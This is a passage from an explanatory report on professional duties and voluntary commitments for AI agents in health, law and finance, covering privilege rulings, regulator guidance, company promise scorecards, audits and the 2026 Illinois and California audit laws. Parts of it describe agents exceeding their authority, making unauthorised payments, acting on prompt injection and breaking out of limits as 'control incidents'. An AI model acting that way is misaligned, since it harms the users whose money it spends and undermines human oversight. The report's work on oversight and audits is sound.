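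- **Candour:** The lawyer must check every citation and correct any false statement to the court.
- **Fees:** If the agent cuts a two-hour letter to 20 minutes, a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge only for the 20 minutes, including the time spent checking.

The opinion also says that a lawyer can't leave an AI tool alone to advise a client or negotiate a claim. An agent could therefore draft the letter about the $1,800, but the lawyer would have to take part in settling for $1,400. England's High Court also warned in June 2025 that lawyers who cite cases invented by AI risk referral to their regulator or proceedings for contempt of court.

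In May 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts through the courts. The software is not allowed to suggest case law, and the client must approve each step. Named solicitors remain fully accountable for what it produces, whereas Utah protected the named clinician from discipline. The English arrangement is better for clients because solicitors who could lose their licences have a reason to check the work.

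A patient who asks a general-purpose agent for legal help without a solicitor may lose the confidentiality that normally comes with one. Two American courts considered this in February 2026. Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges, had used the consumer version of Claude to prepare notes on his defence, which he later gave to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could see the notes. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer, that Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use it, and that Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users typed.

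A court in Michigan protected similar material in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment discrimination case. The plaintiff was representing herself, and her former employer wanted records of her use of ChatGPT. The judge denied the request under a rule that protects material people prepare for a lawsuit. She didn't lose that protection by using ChatGPT, because the judge regarded it as a tool, not as a person to whom she had revealed her plans.

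The rulings differ partly because the rules and facts differed, and neither binds other courts. If the hospital sued for the debt, the patient might be able to protect notes written for that lawsuit. An earlier message to the agent, such as "I did sign the form agreeing to pay," would be harder to protect. Because courts decide whether a conversation is privileged, a company cannot promise that it is, but it can promise to warn users before they discuss a legal dispute and, unless the law forbids it, to tell them when someone demands their records.

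### Finance: the duty depends on the licence

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) interprets it, an American investment adviser is a fiduciary who owes clients care and loyalty throughout the relationship. A client can agree to a narrower service but can't waive the duty altogether. Brokers follow a different standard, Regulation Best Interest, which has applied since 2020. When they recommend an investment to an ordinary customer, they must act in the customer's best interest and not put their own first. They generally don't have to monitor the account afterwards.

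Suppose the patient asks in March whether to sell $1,400 of a fund to pay the hospital, and is told to keep it. In June the fund doubles its fees. An adviser who had agreed to monitor the account should tell the patient, but a broker usually needn't. An agent complicates this distinction because it may check the account every day. The patient would naturally assume it is watching for problems, even if the company behind it is a broker with no duty to do so. The company should state whether the agent monitors investments and what would make it send a warning.

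The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, applies its existing rules to AI. A firm still needs registered people to supervise its business, whatever software it uses. In its 2026 oversight report, from December 2025, FINRA found that firms mostly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information. It warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed their authority or take steps that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider restricting agents, logging their actions and deciding where a person should step in, but the report created no new requirements.

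In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring advisers and brokers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology they use to guide investors. The rule would have covered an agent that favoured funds that were more profitable for the firm. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Advisers' and brokers' existing duties still apply, and the SEC said in its priorities for 2026 that examiners would look at how firms supervise AI and whether their claims about it are accurate.

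Regulators in Asia have concentrated on who is responsible. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI, including agents, that would make the boards and senior managers of financial institutions responsible for managing the risks. In August 2025, a committee of the Reserve Bank of India wrote the report that Mohanty quotes on liability for customers' losses. The report paired that liability with leniency from supervisors after a first mistake, provided the firm had taken precautions such as audits and had not been grossly negligent.

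With this combination, the customer gets the money back either way, and the firm has less reason to hide an error. But the proposal would protect only customers of regulated firms, and a general-purpose agent that suggests selling shares may not be provided by one.

### How the duties compare

| | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Doctors and other clinicians, to patients | Lawyers, to clients and the court | Advisers and brokers, to customers |
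| Is it fiduciary? | Depends on the country | Yes, in common-law countries | Advisers, yes; US brokers have a separate standard |
| What AI does now | Notes, paperwork and, in Utah, some prescriptions | Research, drafting and small debt claims | Summaries, customer checks, lending and payments |
| What people must still do | Decide on treatment, outside pilots such as Utah's | Advise, negotiate and check filings | Supervise the business and answer for recommendations |
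| Gap a commitment could fill | Confidentiality for consumer agents; full review after changes | Warnings about privilege; notice of demands for records | Refunds for losses; clear terms on monitoring |

### When the terms of service say it isn't advice

Developers often use their terms to try to keep general-purpose agents out of this table. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited using its services for tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. But the patient can still ask ChatGPT about the settlement and get a detailed answer. If the answer is wrong, OpenAI can point out that the patient shouldn't have relied on it.

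There is a reasonable case for disclaimers. Many people who ask an agent about a $1,800 bill would never pay a lawyer to look at it. If every answer carried a lawyer's liability, companies might stop their agents from discussing bills, leaving these people without help. A disclaimer is also accurate, since the agent isn't a lawyer.

A disclaimer doesn't settle every legal question, however. It can't exempt a company from a licensing law, for example. Lange argues that some fiduciary relationships arise from the facts and not from a formal status such as trustee. The case for one is stronger when a product is built for sensitive advice, invites users to disclose a lot, and is used over a long period. The billing agent meets all three conditions. Lange thinks even a general-purpose assistant meets them after months of ordinary use, though courts have yet to adopt this view of AI.

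The disclaimer may also weaken a user's legal claim over bad advice, and it supports the argument that the user's exchange with the agent isn't privileged because it was never a request for legal advice.

Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for its system, according to the JAMA Health Forum commentary. But the company had malpractice insurance that held its agent to a physician's standard, Becker's Hospital Review reported, and its agreement with Utah preserved patients' right to seek legal remedies. A patient who read only the terms might have given up a valid claim. The State of Utah later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among its improvements, so a company can evidently revise a disclaimer when a regulator gets involved.

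As a workable compromise, a company could reasonably disclaim responsibility for general information, such as an explanation of how hospital settlements work, but not for its agent's actions. When the agent accepts a settlement, renews a prescription or sells shares, the patient or client has no chance to get a second opinion first.

### A promise of "fiduciary-grade" service

Advertising an agent as "fiduciary-grade" would be imprecise, since even doctors and brokers aren't fiduciaries everywhere. It could also cause legal trouble. DoNotPay sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC accused it of never testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

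A precise version would make several specific promises for each field the agent works in:

- A named professional or licensed firm is answerable for the agent's work, and the company states which decisions that person reviews.
- The company keeps what users disclose confidential, on the terms a clinic or law firm would.
- The company pays for losses caused by negligent advice or actions, up to a stated amount that its insurance covers.
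- Nothing in the terms of service contradicts these promises.
- The agent tells users when a question falls outside these fields, and where they can find a qualified person.

The first promise has to describe the review, because a name alone means little. HealthDay reported that each of Nolla's prescriptions carries a clinician's name, although no person writes the prescription.

A company can keep all of these promises today if it limits the agent to a few fields and pays for the staff and insurance. The last promise is the least certain, because the model has to detect when a question about a bill has become a question about a drug. A developer of a general-purpose agent couldn't honestly make the same promises, and should say so instead of using the professions' language.

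Outsiders can check a good deal without the company's cooperation. Licences are usually on public registers, and anyone can read the terms of service for a clause that cancels the promise. To judge the advice, a consumer group could give 100 invented cases to the agent and to licensed professionals, then have experts grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. The graders should see all the facts of each case, including any the agent failed to ask about. The reviewers in Utah could not see those missing facts. An auditor with access to the company's records would still have to check whether the named professional really reviews what the company says they review.

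## Would companies keep these commitments, and who could check?

A consumer group can test an agent by phoning it or sending it an invented bill, but it can't see a company's training records, accounts or internal tests. For many of the promises proposed so far, the public would have to trust the company or an auditor. The record of earlier promises gives some idea of how far that trust is justified.

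### How companies did on the promises of 2023

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models. For each of the 16 signatories, they searched the documents the company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever those documents showed it had kept its promise. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

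The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies scored at most two points out of three, which limits the average to 21%. Companies also did badly (34%) on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which matters for agents because outsiders find many of the prompt injection attacks that work.

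The best result was 92%, for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies made no models that produce either, so they could hardly break the promise. In the same way, a company whose agents can't spend money would get full marks for a promise about payments. A fair scorecard would score companies only on the promises that apply to them.

These scores measure public evidence rather than conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate document, but only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A score can also be too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

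The scores also do not show that signing changed what companies did. The companies that signed first scored higher, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited what those companies were already doing. To find out, they recommend that each company publish a report, six months after signing, on what it has done about each promise.

### What the makers of agents leave out

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of their 30 agents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. Among the gaps:

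- 25 agents had no published results from the developer's own safety tests.
- 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders.
- 21 had no documented practice of telling people that they are dealing with an AI.
- Four could work on their own but had no documented way to stop them.

Only four agents had a safety report that covered the agent itself and not just its underlying model. Readers can't learn much from a report on the model about an agent that also has tools, memory and a bank account. Nine agents had published capability scores, often without any published safety results.

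The researchers read documents and did not test the agents, so a safeguard may exist without appearing in the index. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. The index stops at the end of 2025, before any of the joint agreements on agents. Still, developers can evidently publish this information, since Claude Code had it in all eight categories, compared with one each for Manus and the agent from Moonshot AI.

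Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to require it. But few of these companies had promised to publish the missing information, so the index is better evidence of how little companies disclose about agents when they have no obligation to than of how often they break promises.

### When a company rewrites its promise

A company can also keep a promise for years and then withdraw it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

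One argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a less careful rival carries on, the world may be no safer and the careful developer loses its influence. But a company gives up little by pausing when it is far ahead, and gives up the most when rivals are close, which is also when it is most tempted to cut corners. The new version therefore removes the pledge in the situation where outsiders had most reason to want it.

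No promise about agents can be permanent, because a limit that is sensible today may be pointless in two years. But a company could promise to give 90 days' notice before weakening a commitment, to keep the old version online, and to finish current tasks under the old terms. For example, if the patient's agent starts the dispute with a $500 limit, the company shouldn't raise the limit to $2,000 in the fourth week.

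### Arguments for and against relying on promises

Speed is the main advantage of a voluntary promise. A company can add a payment limit to its agent this month, while most of the duties in a law Illinois passed in July 2026 don't take effect until January 2028. Promises also let companies learn what works before anyone sets binding rules. Nobody knows yet whether $500 is a good threshold, and ten companies trying different thresholds would find out sooner than a legislature would.

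A promise can also prepare the way for a law. The Illinois law requires large developers to publish much the same kind of safety framework as companies promised at Seoul in 2024. Several companies had already shown what such a framework looks like, and that probably helped, though the similarity doesn't prove that the promise led to the law.

Vague wording is the most obvious drawback, and Wang and colleagues' study gives a rough measure of it. The two scorers used the same questions but initially disagreed on 24% of the answers, partly because the promises were ambiguous. If two careful researchers can't agree on whether a company has kept a promise, a journalist is unlikely to be able to show that the company broke it.

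Free riders are harder to deal with, since a developer that keeps a demanding promise can lose customers to rivals that never made it. Joint promises would help, but companies may avoid them for fear of breaking antitrust law. Mohanty proposes that government AI safety institutes lead an open standards process, which might reduce that fear because the companies wouldn't be settling the rules among themselves in private.

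Critics also worry that promises delay regulation. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that in late September 2026, the heads of AI companies joined President Trump in an accord endorsing self-regulation while California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding which AI bills to sign. Newsom still signed a limit on automated firing decisions the day after the accord.

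The effect on Congress is harder to judge. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, blamed its inaction on special interests that profit from a lack of regulation, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). But a company that makes promises can also support legislation. Anthropic backed the Illinois bill and sent representatives to the signing.

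Mohanty accepts that promises alone rest on trust, and his remedy is to have independent bodies verify them.

### What a checkable promise needs

A promise becomes checkable when it has a technical standard, a test, an auditor with access, a published result and a consequence for failure. For a promise that the patient's agent will ask before spending more than $500, these might be:

| Part | Example |
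|---|---|
| Technical standard | "Spending" includes instalments and payments by other agents, and the software records every approval in a set format |
| Test | Testers give the agent 300 invented bills, some of which invite it to split a payment |
| Auditor with access | The auditor compares real payments with the approval records |
| Published result | The company reports every payment that lacked approval, with the product version and dates |
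| Consequence | The company refunds those payments and loses its certificate if it doesn't fix the fault |

Without the standard, one auditor might count a $1,400 payment split into three instalments as a breach and another might not. Auditors would also need access, since otherwise they could check only what a consumer group already can.

The penalty needed to deter a company from breaking its promise depends on how likely an auditor is to notice. Suppose a company saves $300,000 a year by ignoring its promise. If an auditor has a 10% chance of finding out each year, the company still gains on average from any penalty below $3 million. If the chance is 50%, a penalty above $600,000 is enough to deter it. Lost customers count as part of the penalty. Giving auditors better access can therefore deter a company as effectively as a much larger fine, which is useful when the promise is voluntary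 and a large fine is unlikely.

### Standards and certificates for agents

The US government began work on technical standards for agents in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers voluntary guidelines that feed into industry standards, protocols that let agents work together, and research on identity and security. The research includes security tests that consumers could use to compare products, which is close to what the patient needs.

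NIST published two sets of advice in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, one contains ten principles for identifying agents and controlling their access, some of which current technology can't meet. The other, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), was written with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency and covers agents that break out of their limits. "Super Intelligence" is the term federal agencies must now use for AI.

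These practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though they may also suit deployers. A company following them would monitor its agents, keep evidence, shut down unwanted activity and check its barriers before restarting. It would then tell the people affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

They also define a "control incident", which a company could use in a promise to report failures. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits or undermine human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives unauthorised payments as one example.

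However, the definition counts an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker asked for it. Under such a promise, the company might have to report the payment if the patient's agent ignored its limit and paid $1,800 unprompted, but not if a stranger's email caused the same payment. The distinction helps engineers find the cause, but the patient loses the money either way, so a promise to report incidents should cover both.

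Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. The standard doesn't measure what a particular agent does, so a billing firm with excellent procedures could still have an agent that misreads one bill in ten.

Staufer and colleagues found that the makers of business agents rely heavily on similar certificates. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, lists several for its Breeze agents. An outside company also tested the product by trying to break into it, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results, so customers can't tell whether the testers found any weaknesses.

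Mohanty suggests a marketplace of agents certified by independent bodies, particularly for healthcare, law and finance. A certificate for the agent itself would be more useful to a patient than one for the company's management, provided it lapsed whenever the agent gained a new tool, as Feng and colleagues propose for their autonomy certificates.

### What an auditor would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for checking AI companies. It proposes that independent experts verify what the leading developers claim about safety and security, and judge the companies' practices against outside standards. The auditors would see information that the public can't, and publish their conclusions without revealing trade secrets.

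Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and for the top two levels they assumed large investments.

| Level | Time and access | What an audit could find | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks or a few months; use of several versions of a model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Already |
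| 2. Moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Serious attempts to deceive the auditors | Possibly late 2027 |

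A level 1 auditor could watch the patient's agent stop at $500 in a test, but would largely have to take the company's word that customers get the same version. A level 2 auditor would check that they do, and would rerun some of the company's own tests, which would help check the attack success rates that companies promise to publish. Neither level of audit is likely to expose a company that sets out to deceive.

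This is more than the existing agreements offer. The auditor under the US Joint Commitment assesses whether controls work as the company intends. The Chinese signatories have offered to accept public supervision, but they are not known to have given the public access to their records. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures of success instead of accepting the company's.

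They also argue that auditors should examine the whole company. An audit of one product can miss a more capable model that staff use internally, or weak security around the computers that store it. Because AI products change constantly, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors should therefore state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings should lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, for instance when the developer changes the model.

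Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that has supervised the auditors of American listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

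Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, and those organisations would probably gain business from the plan. This is a reason to ask for evidence that early audits find problems the companies had missed, though not a reason to reject the plan.

The plan also covers only frontier developers, and an audit of the company that built the model would reveal little about the billing firm. A months-long audit would be far too expensive for a firm with 2,000 patients, but the firm could pay an accountant or security firm for a few days' work each year to compare a random sample of payments with the approvals on record.

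### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

Companies don't have to promise anything about their agents, but a false promise can break the law. If the billing firm advertises that its agent always asks before spending more than $500, and the agent doesn't, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deceptive. The FTC took action against DoNotPay on similar grounds over its "robot lawyer". The firm can still drop the promise for the future.

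This route works best for precise promises, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to make vague ones. Only pressure from customers or competitors is likely to overcome that advice.

A contract can give someone other than a regulator the right to enforce a promise. If the $500 limit is in the patient's agreement with the billing firm, the patient can sue for breach of contract, although few people would do so over a few hundred dollars. Contracts between businesses are more likely to work. Before the billing firm buys an agent, it could require the developer to give notice of changes and hand over logs after an incident. The hospital has no contract with either company, but it could set conditions for any agent that uses its website.

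Large customers have more bargaining power than the patient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. A public hospital system could refuse to buy a billing agent without an audited approval record. Its refusal wouldn't directly protect patients who choose an agent for themselves, unless the developer sold everyone the same version.

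Insurers have their own reasons to check. Suppose the firm serves 10,000 patients a year and its agent costs one in 100 of them $400. An insurer that covers these losses has to collect at least $40,000, or $4 a patient. If audited approvals cut losses from 100 to 20, the cost falls to 80 cents a patient, and the insurer can offer a discount to firms that keep the promise. But an insurer cares only about losses it has to pay for, so it may not care whether the agent tells the clerk that it is an AI.

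Insurance policies don't always make clear whether they cover AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier companies that sell to governments to have explicit cover. A firm that promises refunds for its agent's mistakes should first check that its policy doesn't exclude those mistakes.

### The Illinois and California laws

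Two states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Illinois requires developers to have audits, while California regulates the people who carry them out.

Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency will receive each audit report, and the public will get a redacted summary. WTOP News reported that New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the state's law to apply.

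The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer complies with its own framework. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* adds that false statements about compliance become illegal on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin. A company's published promise will therefore have legal force, though only the attorney general can bring a case. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, as long as the framework covers the required subjects and the company publishes any important change within 30 days. The law would have required Anthropic to announce a change like the one it made in February, but wouldn't obviously have prevented it.

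TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That is a fair concern if a framework is vague, as the people who scored the White House promises found, but a much weaker one if the framework sets thresholds an auditor can measure.

The Illinois frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyber-attacks, so auditors won't have to examine whether an agent contests hospital bills properly. The law is still a useful model for agents because it combines a company's own commitments with an outside check and a penalty for lying.

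Newsom signed California's two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes one of their sponsors, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". Neither law requires a company to have an audit, however. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they create two tiers of auditor:

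- **Registered auditors.** From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could bias them, and their reports must describe the limits of the audit.
- **Independent verification organisations.** Auditors can also apply for a higher, voluntary status by showing that they have expertise in AI risks. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria.

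Nine days after signing, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked for advice by mid-November on stronger measures, including placing verification organisations inside frontier companies.

California's SB 813 encourages audits by letting them count as evidence in lawsuits over harm from AI models. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour, though the meaning of the phrase is unclear. A company can also reuse earlier work, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 assessment, if that work meets substantially similar requirements. Courts should be careful with such evidence, because a good review of a firm's management doesn't show that its agent had permission to accept the $1,400 settlement.

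The registration rule also may not cover audits of voluntary commitments, because it applies only to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. For example, no state law requires an agent to ask before it spends $500, so an auditor who checked only that promise might not have to register or meet the independence rules. A company that wants the public to believe the result could still hire a registered auditor and publish the full report.
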